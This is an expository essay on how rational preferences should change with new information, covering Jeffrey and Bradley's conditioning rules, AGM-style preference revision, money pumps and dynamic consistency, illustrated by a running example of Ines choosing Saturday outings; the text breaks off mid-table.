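# How preferences should change when an agent's viewpoint changes

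## Preferences and the ways a viewpoint can change

Decision theory studies how a reasonable agent's beliefs, desires and choices fit together. In this field, a preference is an agent's ranking of one alternative above, below or level with another, all things considered. Philosophers and economists have proposed rules about which changes in preference a reasonable person may undergo and how she should plan for those she expects.

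On Monday, Ines prefers a hill walk on Saturday to an afternoon at the museum, but by Saturday she prefers the museum. Her preference could have changed for several reasons. On Thursday, she may have seen a forecast of rain for Saturday. Or she may have learned nothing new, but a colleague's question about how she was getting to the hills led her to compare the hours each outing would involve in the car, which she had known about but never weighed. The walk may have appealed to her five days ahead, but not at six in the morning in a warm bed. Or the change may have taken ten years instead of five days, and Ines has become someone who doesn't much care for hills. Her ranking reverses in the same direction in each case, but whether she has made a mistake, and whether she should have done anything about it on Monday, seems to depend on which of these happened.

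### Rankings, credences and utilities

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a preference always compares alternatives, whereas a desire can concern one thing alone. Completeness, one of two conditions theorists usually add, requires that for any two alternatives, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them level. Ines meets it for Saturday if she can place the walk, the museum and staying at home in some order. Meeting it for everything at once is much harder. *Preferences* gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A person who forms a ranking where she had none has changed her preferences without reversing any of them. Many theorists require only that it be possible to fill the gaps without breaking any other rule, a weaker condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia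 of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If Ines prefers the walk over the museum, and the museum over staying in, she should prefer the walk over staying in. Some philosophers doubt even transitivity. A buyer might compare two cars by speed, the next two by safety and the last two by looks, and so end up with no consistent order. John Broome replies that how desirable a fully described option is should not depend on what it is compared with.

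A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. On Monday Ines's credence in rain is 0.3. A utility is a number for how much she values a complete outcome, say 10 for a dry walk, 0 for a wet one and 6 for the museum in any weather. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured utilities using gambles. On this scale, a 6 means that Ines is indifferent between the museum and a gamble with a 60% chance of the dry walk and a 40% chance of the wet one. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so 5, 17 and 25 would serve as well as 0, 6 and 10. We therefore cannot tell from the numbers alone whether Ines cares more about her Saturday than her brother does about his.

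Expected utility is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On Monday the walk has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and the museum has 6. If the forecast raises her credence in rain to 0.6, the walk's expected utility falls to 4 and she prefers the museum. Her preference switches when that credence passes 0.4.

This way of setting out a decision, with states of the world in one place and outcomes in another, comes from Leonard Savage's theory of 1954. Jeffrey, in 1965, did away with the separation. In his theory an agent has preferences among propositions of every kind, and the desirability of a proposition is how welcome the news of its truth would be. To find it, one splits the proposition p into the different ways p₁, p₂ and so on in which it could be true, and averages:

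Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

where P(pᵢ | p) is the credence in pᵢ on the supposition that p is true. Suppose Ines thinks that on a dry Saturday she would walk with probability 0.9 and otherwise go to the museum. "Saturday is dry" then has a desirability of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. In Savage's theory she has beliefs about the weather and no preferences about it.

A change can enter Savage's table in two obvious places, the credences in states and the utilities of outcomes. In Jeffrey's theory, however, one can always split a proposition further, so there is no bottom layer of outcomes, and the line between a changed belief and a changed taste has to be drawn in some other way.

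### Fundamental and derived preferences

A preference is derived if the agent holds it because of other preferences together with beliefs, and fundamental otherwise. Wanting an umbrella because one expects rain is derived. So is Ines's preference for the walk, which rests on how she ranks the outcomes and how likely she thinks rain is. The forecast reversed that preference without changing the values of 10, 6 and 0 she gives the outcomes. Those unchanged values are part of the explanation, since someone who didn't mind getting wet would still have preferred the walk.

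Information can also change preferences that are not derived. Suppose Ines reads about a fatal fall and afterwards dislikes every hill, including gentle ones that she knows are safe. The news caused her taste to change, but nothing she now believes justifies the change. A preference can also be partly derived. Ines may like being outdoors both for its own sake and because she thinks it keeps her healthy. If she lost that belief, she would still like being outdoors.

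There is a decent but inconclusive argument that an agent must have some fundamental preferences. If someone keeps asking Ines why she prefers one thing to another, her reasons either stop, go round in a circle or continue forever. A finite mind can't hold an endless chain of reasons, and a circle seems to justify nothing, so her reasons presumably stop at something she just likes. The argument is inconclusive because attitudes that support one another may be less absurd than a circular proof.

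A more influential doubt is whether fundamental preferences ever change. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices, income and information, can explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. On their account, someone who gives up last decade's jacket wanted social distinction all along, and the jacket no longer provides it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences points to appetites that vary with blood sugar and hormones, and to the common experience of outgrowing childhood pleasures. One can nearly always explain such cases by inventing a hidden constant preference, but eventually that explanation becomes harder to believe than a change in preferences.

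The distinction affects how we can criticise a preference. Philosophers in a tradition that goes back to David Hume hold that we can rationally criticise a derived preference by criticising the beliefs it rests on, but can criticise a fundamental preference only for conflicting with other preferences. A Humean could ask Ines whether Thursday's forecast was any good, but would have nothing to ask about her ten-year loss of interest in hills.

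### States of mind or patterns of choice

What counts as a change also depends on what a preference is. Most philosophers accept the mentalist reading, on which a preference is a state of mind that helps explain choices. On the behaviourist reading, which the economist Paul Samuelson championed in 1938, a preference is a pattern in the choices themselves. Preferences are then automatically complete, since a person who has to choose always chooses something. This reading also lets us attribute preferences to institutions or machines without supposing that they have minds.

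From the outside, though, the changes that could lead Ines to choose the museum look much alike. A behaviourist could tell some of them apart by offering her bets on the weather, and Savage proved that a rich enough set of preferences among acts fixes both credences and utilities. But the set has to include acts that nobody could perform, such as one that results in a wet walk whether or not it rains. Some changes would also stay hidden in practice. If the value Ines places on a dry walk slips from 10 to 9, she will switch to the museum at about a 33% chance of rain instead of 40%, but she will do nothing differently unless a forecast falls between those two figures. The mentalist still counts this as a change, while the behaviourist can find it only in the choices Ines would have made if such a forecast had come up.

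### Seven shifts

Philosophers have given separate treatment to at least seven ways in which a viewpoint can shift:

- **New facts.** Thursday's forecast is the plain case.
- **Uncertainty about one's own place.** Ines wakes in a tent with a dead phone. She knows that Saturday will be dry and Sunday wet, and she does not know which day it is.
- **Position in time.** The walk moves from five days away to now, even if she learns nothing in between.
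- **Another person's position.** Ines imagines the walk as her friend with the bad knee will live it. *Moral Thinking* (1981), by the philosopher Richard Hare, contains an argument that starts from exercises of this kind; *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* describes it as treating moral deliberation as a thought experiment in which the deliberator's own preferences change.
- **Attention to other features.** The hours in the car begin to count. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* sets out a distinction of Philip Pettit's that helps here, between preferring a pink living room to a grey one and preferring pink to grey. The first preference concerns particular prospects, the second a property that indefinitely many prospects might have.
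- **New concepts.** Someone tells Ines about orienteering, which she had never heard of. She had not thought it unlikely that she would spend Saturday that way. She had no credence about it whatever.
- **New fundamental preferences.** Ines stops caring for hills. The hardest version is a transformative experience, which teaches what she could not otherwise know and changes her core preferences as well.

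In real cases, these changes happen together. By six in the morning, time has passed, Ines is paying attention to the cold, and she may have just found out how tired she is.

### Proposed standards

Four standards of reasonable behaviour recur. The most familiar, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to carry out the plan she preferred beforehand. The standard example is Ulysses, who would most like to hear the sirens unbound and then sail home, but predicts that he will want to stay once he hears them. A naive Ulysses sets out on that plan anyway and never reaches Ithaca, while a sophisticated Ulysses plans for the change and orders the crew to tie him to the mast. This seems wise, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, some philosophers hold that he still falls short over the voyage as a whole, because he does worse than he could have done if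 his preferences had stayed the same.

Others would say Ulysses is already at fault before he sails, because a reasonable agent's preferences shouldn't reverse in ways she can foresee. If Ines expects to value the museum more by Saturday, she should value it more already. Desire Reflection is a precise version of this requirement. The forecast doesn't make her violate it, because on Monday she can't tell which way the forecast will go. The warm bed does if it changes her preference every week, since she can then predict the change.

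Another common requirement is that an agent rank something the same way under any equivalent description. It is hard to decide which descriptions are equivalent. Suppose a dinner guest declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes one when there is also an orange. Her choices look inconsistent if both options are described as "an apple", but not if the first is described as "the last piece of fruit", which it is polite to leave. But if any difference in description could excuse an apparent inconsistency, no pattern of choices would count as inconsistent. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, proposes that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This limits which redescriptions can excuse a choice, but applying it requires already knowing a good deal about what rationality requires.

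The remaining standard is to change no more preferences than necessary. Suppose a shopper ranks mustard A above B and B above C, and then comes to prefer C to A. If she changes only that pair, her preferences form a cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. To restore transitivity, she can move C to the top, giving C, A, B, or move A to the bottom, giving B, C, A. Each option changes two pairs, while reversing the whole order changes three. Counting changes therefore rules out the full reversal but doesn't decide between the other two orders. That choice requires some further fact, such as whether she now likes A less or C more.

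### Money pumps

The usual argument against the shopper's cycle is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that is certain to leave it worse off. Gustafsson retells an example from 1955. A candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but prefers the assistant post to the full one because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the title. The dean gives the candidate the contract for the full professorship, then charges $20 for each swap, first to the assistant post, then to the associate post, and then back to the full one, so the candidate ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

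To count against a pattern of preference, such a story must show an otherwise rational agent paying for something she could have kept for free, and she must know the whole set-up in advance, since losing money to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. Knowing the set-up at first helps the candidate, who can foresee the last swap and stop at the assistant post. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship for a fee, with no further offers if she accepts. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. If she turns down all three offers, she keeps the full professorship at no charge. She reasons backward from the last offer, at which she would take the assistant post. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and she would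 take the associate post. That makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship with a fee and the associate post, so she pays the fee. This reasoning assumes that at each point she considers only what still lies ahead, which defenders of sticking resolutely to a plan deny.

Extending the argument to preferences that change is harder than it looks. Gustafsson's agents keep the same preferences throughout, and Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in revising them. Suppose Ines holds a museum ticket, pays £5 on Monday to swap it for a place on a guided walk, and pays £5 on Saturday to swap back. She ends up with what she started with, minus £10. If the forecast changed her mind, she lost the money because she lacked that information on Monday, and hardly anyone would call her unreasonable. If she does this every week, the criticism is stronger.

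Even then she has a defence. Brian Hedden has compared the successive stages of one agent to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two rational people with different aims both do worse than they could have done together. Gustafsson replies that the stages of a money-pump victim all share the same preferences and so have no such excuse. But Monday's Ines and Saturday's Ines have different preferences, so this reply doesn't apply to them. Their joint loss may show that something has gone wrong between them, but it doesn't settle which of them should have given way, or whether either should have. We therefore need to ask, for each kind of shift in viewpoint, whether any of the four standards binds the agent. The answer may well differ between a forecast and a change of character.

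## How preferences follow from new facts

A forecast is the easiest of these shifts to assess, because there is a worked-out rule for how Ines's preferences should respond to it. The philosopher Richard Bradley built the rule on Jeffrey's theory of desirability, and his *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) presents three versions, each of which lets more change than the one before. In classical conditioning, the agent gains information but keeps her prior beliefs and fundamental desires. Jeffrey conditioning lets her prior beliefs change too, and generalised conditioning also lets her desires change. Anyone who agrees with Stigler and Becker that tastes are fixed would not need generalised conditioning.

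Suppose Ines is choosing between two concerts on Saturday evening. As with the walk and the museum, she values the outdoor concert at 10 if it's dry and 0 if it's wet, and the indoor one at 6 in any weather. When her credence in rain is 0.3, the outdoor concert has an expected value of 7, as the walk did, so she prefers it. A forecast then raises her credence to 0.8. The outdoor concert's expected value falls to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, so she now prefers the indoor one, though she values each outcome the same as before.

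Ordinary expected utility is enough up to this point. But Ines also has preferences about the rain itself, the trains home and a picnic that afternoon, and the forecast affects all of them. Bradley's rule applies to all her preferences at once.

### Learning something for certain

Let p and v be Ines's credences and desirabilities before she learns anything, and q and w her credences and desirabilities afterwards. X is any proposition, A is what she learns, and AX is the proposition that both are true. T is a tautology, which is true whatever happens, such as "it will rain or it won't". If she becomes certain of A and learns nothing else, classical conditioning gives:

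q(X) = p(X | A) = p(AX) / p(A)

w(X) = v(X | A) = v(AX) − v(A) + v(T)

The first line is the standard rule for credences. The second uses conditional desirability, v(X | A), which measures how welcome the news of X would be to someone who already took A for granted. We subtract v(A) because A is not news to that person, and we add v(T) so that the tautology keeps the same value.

Suppose Ines at first thinks she is equally likely to end up at either concert, whatever the weather. "It rains" then has a desirability of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3, and "it stays dry" has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The tautology's desirability is their weighted average, 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5. If she then learns for certain that it will rain, the outdoor concert's desirability becomes 0 − 3 + 6.5 = 3.5, and the indoor concert's becomes 6 − 3 + 6.5 = 9.5. Only the gap between them matters, and it is still 6, so the higher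 number doesn't mean the indoor concert has improved. "It rains" now has a desirability of 6.5, the same as the tautology, because she already knows it.

A conditional desirability is an attitude Ines has now, under a supposition. In *Conditional desirability*, Bradley (1999) distinguished it from the attitude she would form if she learned that the supposition was true. The two are usually the same. In an example from *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007), a dinner guest would rather bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. Once he phones and learns the menu, he should adopt the preference he already had for it. But a person who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it may form new attitudes that the information alone doesn't support.

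These cases differ in whether the agent's conditional desires are rigid. Conditional desire is rigid if w(X | A) = v(X | A) for every X, which means that learning A doesn't change how the agent compares things on the supposition that A is true. Bradley proved that if the agent becomes certain of A and her conditional desires are rigid, her new attitudes must be the ones that classical conditioning gives.

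Jeffrey and others took the desirability of X given A to be v(AX), without subtracting v(A). On any one supposition the two definitions rank everything alike, so Ines's preferences about concerts in the rain can't decide between them. Bradley supports the subtraction with a rough money pump, which assumes that money has constant value and the tautology is worth nothing. If Ines would pay more for A and X together than she would pay in total for A and then for X given A, a trader could sell her the pair and buy back the parts for less. (Bradley describes these trades in the opposite direction, in which the trader would lose money.) The argument will persuade few people who don't already think of desirabilities as prices.

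A better reason for subtracting v(X) is that it lets us describe some ordinary changes of mind. Someone who decides to get fit may start to find a long walk to work more desirable without changing her view of phoning her mother on the way. Walking and phoning together then become more desirable, but phoning given the walk does not. If conditional desirability were just v(AX), we would have to say that phoning given the walk had become more desirable too.

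### When the evidence is uncertain

Forecasts seldom make anyone certain. Jeffrey's rule for credences applies when evidence shifts an agent's credences across a partition, a set of possibilities exactly one of which is true. Here the partition is rain and dry weather. If A₁, A₂ and so on are its cells, then for any proposition X:

q(X) = Σ p(X | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

Suppose Ines thinks the trains will run late with probability 0.5 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. When her credence in rain goes from 0.3 to 0.8, her credence in late trains goes from 0.22 to 0.42. For desirabilities, Bradley proposes:

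w(X) = Σ v(XAᵢ) × q(Aᵢ | X) − k, where k = Σ v(Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ) − v(T)

The sum in the first part adds up the old values of the ways X could be true, weighted by the new credences. For the two concerts it gives 2 and 6, as before. The term k is how much better the world is, according to the evidence, than the agent thought. At the new credences, the average value of rain and dry weather is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4, down from 6.5, so k is −2.5. Subtracting k raises the values of the concerts to 4.5 and 8.5. Since k is the same for every proposition, it never affects a ranking.

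The formula rests on the principle that a change in how likely two things are should not alter how much better one is than the other. Bradley would much rather teach advanced decision theory than introductory logic, and a rumour about which course the head of department will assign him shouldn't change the strength of that preference. Likewise, dry weather was 5 points better than rain for Ines before the forecast and still is. Jeffrey's theory can therefore distinguish changed beliefs from changed tastes without a bottom layer of outcomes. As long as nothing has shifted inside the cells, the differences in value between them change when tastes change but not when beliefs do.

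A new fact can change a preference in two ways. Bradley is unsure whether he wants a lunch invitation from a friend who serves either takeaway pizza, which he likes, or homemade lasagne, which he can barely stomach. His wife reminds him that they had lasagne last time, which makes him certain they would have pizza, so he now hopes to be invited. This fact changes what he expects to happen if he is invited. In his other example, he has hay fever and the friend might set the table outside. The pollen count doesn't affect where they eat, but a low count makes eating outside more attractive. The concert is similar, since the forecast makes sitting outdoors worse without changing the chance that Ines's choice will cause rain.

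Jeffrey's rule also lets an agent reverse a change in her preferences. If the forecasters withdraw their warning and Ines's credence in rain returns to 0.3, her old preferences return too. They can't return after classical conditioning, because her credence in a dry evening has dropped to zero and conditioning can't raise a credence from zero.

### Where rigidity fails

Bradley argues for rigidity on the grounds that the probability of rain should not affect how Ines ranks things on the supposition that it rains. This is plausible for her tastes. It is less plausible for her beliefs, as Bradley admits, and least plausible where actions are involved. Ines first thought that, if it rained, she was as likely to be outdoors as indoors. Once she has seen the forecast, she will probably buy a ticket for the indoor concert, so her credence in being outdoors if it rains falls, and the partition into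 rain and dry weather is no longer rigid.

We can handle this by revising in stages. First Ines adjusts to the forecast, which puts the concerts at 4.5 and 8.5. Then she takes account of her own likely choice. If her credence that she will go to the indoor concert rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the same formula, applied to a partition into the two concerts, moves them to 2.9 and 6.9. The gap between them is still 4, but the indoor concert is now closer to the tautology, which is at 6.5. If she became certain of going, the two would have the same value. Wolfgang Spohn and Ethan Bolker saw a paradox in this, because an agent who has firmly decided on something good becomes indifferent to the news that she will do it. Jeffrey replied that she is indifferent because she is already doing it, so her indifference gives her no reason to stop.

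Other people's choices raise the same difficulty. In another of Bradley's examples, he turns down a trip to the seaside because his friends will probably go sailing, which he dislikes. He then hears on the radio that no boats are launching. If he conditions on that alone, the seaside looks very attractive. But his friends have probably heard the news too and stayed at home, and being at the seaside without them is the outcome he likes least. He has to work out how the news changes their preferences before he can form his own, and no general formula covers that step. In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Bradley (2005) concluded that the methods of conditioning are tools for judgement and not valid rules of inference. That seems right. Ines can use the formulas to work out what follows if her conditional attitudes haven't changed, but she has to judge for herself whether they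 have.

### Coming to enjoy the rain

So far Ines's tastes have been fixed. Suppose that after a few wet festivals she finds she enjoys music in the rain, and a wet evening outdoors rises from 0 to 8. Generalised conditioning gives her new desirabilities:

w(X) = Σ [v(XAᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X)

To compute w(X), we take the old desirability of each way X could be true, add the amount by which its cell has risen or fallen, and average the results using the new credences. This formula follows from rigidity. In Jeffrey's theory, w(X) is the average of the values w(XAᵢ). By the definition of conditional desirability, w(XAᵢ) equals w(X | Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − w(T). Rigidity lets us replace w(X | Aᵢ) with the old v(X | Aᵢ), and expanding this by the same definition gives the expression in brackets.

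The rule therefore shifts everything within a cell by the same amount, so the choice of cells matters a great deal. Suppose we keep the partition into rain and dry weather. Ines's change of taste raises the desirability of rain from 3 to 7, if we again treat her as equally likely to be at either concert. The rule then adds 4 to everything that could happen in the rain, including sitting indoors. If we give outdoor rain a cell of its own, the rule adds 8 to that cell and nothing to the others. With the credence in rain at 0.8, the results are as follows (leaving out the constant that would keep the tautology in place):

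| | Before | Cells: rain, dry | Cells: outdoor rain, indoor rain, dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, wet | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Outdoors, dry | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Indoors, wet | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Indoors, dry | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Outdoor concert overall | 2 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Indoor concert overall | 6 | 9.2 | 6 |

With the coarse partition, Ines still prefers the indoor concert by 4 points, as if she had come to like the sound of rain on the roof. With the finer one, she prefers the outdoor concert, as she should. The coarse partition fails because her conditional preference given rain has switched from indoors to outdoors.

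So we can apply the rule properly only if we already know where Ines's tastes changed. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, notes Bradley's result that generalised conditioning on a suitable partition can take an agent from any coherent set of attitudes to any other. The rule can expose an inconsistency if Ines claims that only her view of outdoor rain has changed and then starts to prefer wet evenings indoors, but it can't show that any coherent change was unreasonable in itself.

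### The smallest change that restores consistency

Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff start from the comparisons themselves, without credences or desirabilities. They adapted a theory of belief revision known as AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. That theory concerns how to accept a new belief that contradicts old ones while giving up as little as possible. Hansson treats an agent's preferences in the same way, as a list of statements such as "the outdoor concert is at least as good as the indoor one". According to *Preference Change*, a short book on the decision theory of the subject, he distinguishes four ways in which the list can change. In revision, the agent adopts a new preference. In contraction, she gives one up without putting another in its place, as when Ines no longer has a view about which concert is better. In addition, a new alternative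 joins the ranking, and in subtraction, one drops out. (Bradley handles new alternatives with a separate rule.)

An agent can also be partly undecided. For example, someone may remember preferring one of two novels to *Death on the Nile* but forget which. Hansson represents her with a set of rankings instead of a single one, and counts her as having a preference only if every ranking in the set contains it. In this case, one ranking places only the first novel above *Death on the Nile*, and the other places only the second above it. The statement "one or the other is better than *Death on the Nile*" holds because it is true in both rankings, but she doesn't count as preferring either particular novel.

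Most of the interest lies in revision. Suppose Ines ranks Saturday's options in the order outdoor concert, indoor concert, cinema, home, and then comes to prefer the cinema to the outdoor concert. Twelve strict orders of the four options contain this new preference. Hansson's method picks the ones that reverse the fewest comparisons. As with the shopper's mustards, two tie for the smallest change:

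- **Move the cinema up:** cinema, outdoor concert, indoor concert, home.
- **Move the outdoor concert down:** indoor concert, cinema, outdoor concert, home.

Each revision reverses two comparisons. To choose between them, Hansson adds a priority index, which marks some alternatives as "loosened" so that comparisons involving them change first. If Ines has just seen a wonderful film, the cinema is loosened and moves to the top, while her ranking of the two concerts stays the same. If she has just listened to a bad band on a cold hillside, the outdoor concert is loosened and drops below the cinema.

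In Haret and Wallner's *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021), the agent ranks comparisons between alternatives instead of marking the alternatives themselves. When she can't keep every comparison, she keeps those she ranks highest. In a three-item version of the problem, if she has no ranking between the two comparisons in conflict, she gives up both. She then has the new preference but no settled place for the remaining item. Haret and Wallner aim only to ensure that the agent makes such choices coherently, not to determine which choice is correct.

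### Why change as little as possible?

The AGM approach rests on conservatism, which Grüne-Yanoff states as the principle that an agent is justified in keeping a preference that fits with her others until something defeats it, such as a better reason against it. Three arguments support this principle. First, revising preferences takes effort, both to work out what has to change and to make the change last, as when someone tries to give up smoking. Second, preferences preserve the results of earlier thinking, so a person may sensibly keep one whose reasons she has forgotten. Third, people's plans and sense of identity depend on their preferences being fairly stable.

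These practical considerations support a presumption more than a strict requirement. Stored reasoning is worth keeping only if it was any good. The arguments also assume that preferences are real states of mind. *Preference Change* points out that on a behaviourist view it is hard to see what the drawbacks of revising them would be.

Even where the presumption holds, the smallest change isn't always the best one. Grüne-Yanoff gives the example of a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Reversing the whole order would normally be excessive. But if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef and cook similarly, whatever put Chinese above one is probably a reason to put it above the other. Grüne-Yanoff concedes that the AGM model can't easily represent this, because the priority index can't express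 that one comparison must change if another does.

### Choosing between the two approaches

Grüne-Yanoff makes four criticisms of Bradley's model, two of which concern how a change begins. In one example, a regular customer at a lunch spot with 23 items on the menu realises that she has reversed her preference between two of them, and wonders how to revise the rest. Bradley's model requires her to supply consistent new desirabilities for the whole menu, which is what she wanted help with. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that the model is unrealistic, because changes often begin with a single comparison, and that it leaves out how such a change spreads to other preferences.

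This is fair for bare reversals, but a forecast first changes Ines's credence in rain. That change reverses her preference between the concerts and affects many of her other preferences. It should put her off Saturday's picnic, for instance. Bradley's rule automatically lowers the picnic in her ranking. If the AGM model's only input were that she now ranks the indoor concert above the outdoor one, it would leave the picnic where it was. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that the AGM model has difficulty with preferences that depend on other things in this way.

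Counting reversed comparisons can also leave many rankings tied when the menu is long. Suppose the two reversed dishes were first and last in the customer's ranking. Each of the 21 dishes between them must then change places with one or the other, and she can do this in 22 ways that all reverse the same number of comparisons. Without a priority index, the AGM model helps her only slightly more than Bradley's does.

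The other two criticisms are that Bradley's model has no measure of how similar two sets of preferences are and that it has trouble with some kinds of incompleteness. Bradley can represent an undecided agent as a group of "avatars" with different desirabilities, who must all agree before she counts as having a preference. But each avatar's preferences have to be transitive. Hansson's model can drop that requirement, so it can represent someone who ranks A above B and B above C but has never compared A with C.

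This can affect later revisions. Suppose she comes to prefer C to B, and later B to A. If she has never compared A with C, she can keep her preference for C over B. If she already preferred A to C, she must give up either that preference or her preference for C over B. A defender of Bradley can reply that a rational agent has to accept what follows from her preferences, so she should fill in the missing comparison rather than preserve its absence. This reply is reasonable if transitivity is a requirement on her actual preferences, but less so if it only limits how she may fill the gaps.

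Grüne-Yanoff also tries adding measures of similarity to Bradley's model and finds them misleading. One counts the options whose desirability changes. By that measure, dropping the outdoor concert from first place to last is no bigger a change than dropping it to third, because only one option moves in each case. Another adds up the sizes of the changes. If the three restaurants start with evenly spaced values of 3, 2 and 1, this measure rates a complete reversal as no larger than the more modest repairs, which Grüne-Yanoff thinks is plainly wrong.

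It isn't always clear which of two changes in preference is smaller. Suppose the diner's liking for Afghan food falls from 3 to 1.9 and her liking for Chinese food rises from 1 to 2.1, while Bangladeshi food stays at 2. All three comparisons reverse, though neither value has moved far. If Afghan food instead fell to 0.9 and nothing else moved, only two comparisons would reverse, but her opinion of Afghan food would have changed much more. Which change is smaller depends on whether people mainly store comparisons or strengths of liking, and Grüne-Yanoff allows that each measure suits a different view of this. Counting reversed comparisons is the natural choice when comparisons are all we have, but it discards information when we know how much someone likes each option.

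### What started the change

Both approaches take the initial change as given and work out what should follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, Hansson separated the formation of a new preference from the adjustments that restore consistency, and his model covers only the adjustments. Haret and Wallner also set aside where the new preference came from. Bradley's first two models do trace a new preference back to a new credence, but they don't assess whether the forecast was credible. When tastes change, generalised conditioning treats Ines the same whether she learned to enjoy the rain at festivals or took a pill that made her enjoy it.

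This matters because we often criticise a change in preference for its source. *Preference Change* gives the example of someone whose preference for a life partner varies with the weather. Each time it changed, he could make his other preferences consistent with it, either by Bradley's formula or by the smallest possible number of reversals, but most of us would still think there was something wrong with him.

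## Whether a plan survives new information

Ines could decide on Monday, without waiting for the forecast, to go to the outdoor concert if the forecast is good and the indoor one if it is bad. If she maximises expected utility and conditions on what she learns, she will still want to follow this plan on Thursday. Agents who evaluate uncertain options in other ways often won't want to follow their earlier plans, and economists and philosophers disagree about whether that is a fault.

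### Dynamic consistency and consequentialism

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, pairs dynamic consistency with consequentialism. Dynamic consistency requires an agent to carry out the plan she preferred beforehand. Consequentialism (unrelated to the moral doctrine of that name) requires that her preferences at any point depend only on what is still uncertain and what she can still get. Prizes she has missed, events that might have happened and choices she has already made don't count. If Ines is choosing between the concerts with rain likely, it shouldn't matter to her that a dry forecast would have won her a bet.

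Most arguments in this area also assume reduction, which means that an agent judges a plan only by the outcome it gives in each state of the world. Someone who would pay to learn the outcome sooner, just to end the suspense, violates this assumption even if she is otherwise sensible.

### From the two conditions to conditioning

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and someone draws one ball. If it is yellow, the agent makes no bet and receives a sum x, which is either £90 or nothing. If it isn't yellow, she learns this and then bets on red or black, winning £90 if she is correct.

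Consequentialism implies that x can't affect her choice once she knows the ball isn't yellow, so she prefers the same colour whether x was £90 or nothing. Dynamic consistency implies that the plan she preferred at the start must include that colour, so her initial ranking of the two plans can't depend on x either. The plans are bets on "red" and "black" when x is nothing, and on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" when x is £90. So if she prefers "red" to "black", she must also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

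Under Savage's sure-thing principle, if two options give the same outcome in some states, changing that outcome for both should not change which option the agent prefers.

The two conditions also determine how she should update. Suppose she maximises expected utility with credences P and utilities u, and may learn that an event E has occurred. Let f and g be two options that both give the outcomes of h if E doesn't occur. At the start, she prefers f to g if

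Σ(s in E) P(s)u(f(s)) + Σ(s not in E) P(s)u(h(s)) > Σ(s in E) P(s)u(g(s)) + Σ(s not in E) P(s)u(h(s))

The second sum is the same on both sides, so it cancels. Dividing what remains by P(E) turns each P(s) into P(s)/P(E), which is her credence in s given E. After learning E, she must therefore rank f and g as someone who has conditioned on E would.

Several theorems make this precise under different assumptions. *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) builds consequentialism into the framework and excludes events to which the agent gives no weight. Under these assumptions, dynamic consistency and a complete, transitive ranking at every point are together equivalent to the sure-thing principle plus Bayesian updating.

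Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, starts from behaviour in decision trees, which may contain both known chances and events of unknown probability. The agent must behave in any part of a tree as she would if that part were the whole tree. The consequences she chooses must also depend only on which consequences are available, not on how the tree is arranged. Hammond calls this second requirement consequentialism, but it is stronger than Siniscalchi's condition because it rules out any difference between choosing a plan outright and reaching it step by step. These requirements imply a preference ordering that obeys a form of the sure-thing principle and the independence axiom, its counterpart for known probabilities. If behaviour is also continuous, the agent must maximise expected utility.

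Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, show that when probabilities are known, dynamic consistency and consequentialism imply the independence axiom if the agent also treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the single lottery with the same overall chances. This last condition is the reduction assumption again, and an agent who cares when uncertainty is resolved can reject it and therefore the conclusion.

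Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, relax consequentialism. They keep all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle and add dynamic consistency. The agent's beliefs must then be a single probability measure, which she updates by conditioning, although her choices among known risks may still depart from expected utility.

### A bettor who would pay not to know

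Daniel Ellsberg used an urn like this one in 1961 to argue that reasonable people break the sure-thing principle. They prefer betting on "red" to betting on "black", but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single set of credences can produce both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse.

A bettor who ranks bets by their worst-case probability of winning has exactly these preferences:

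| Bet | Possible probability of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
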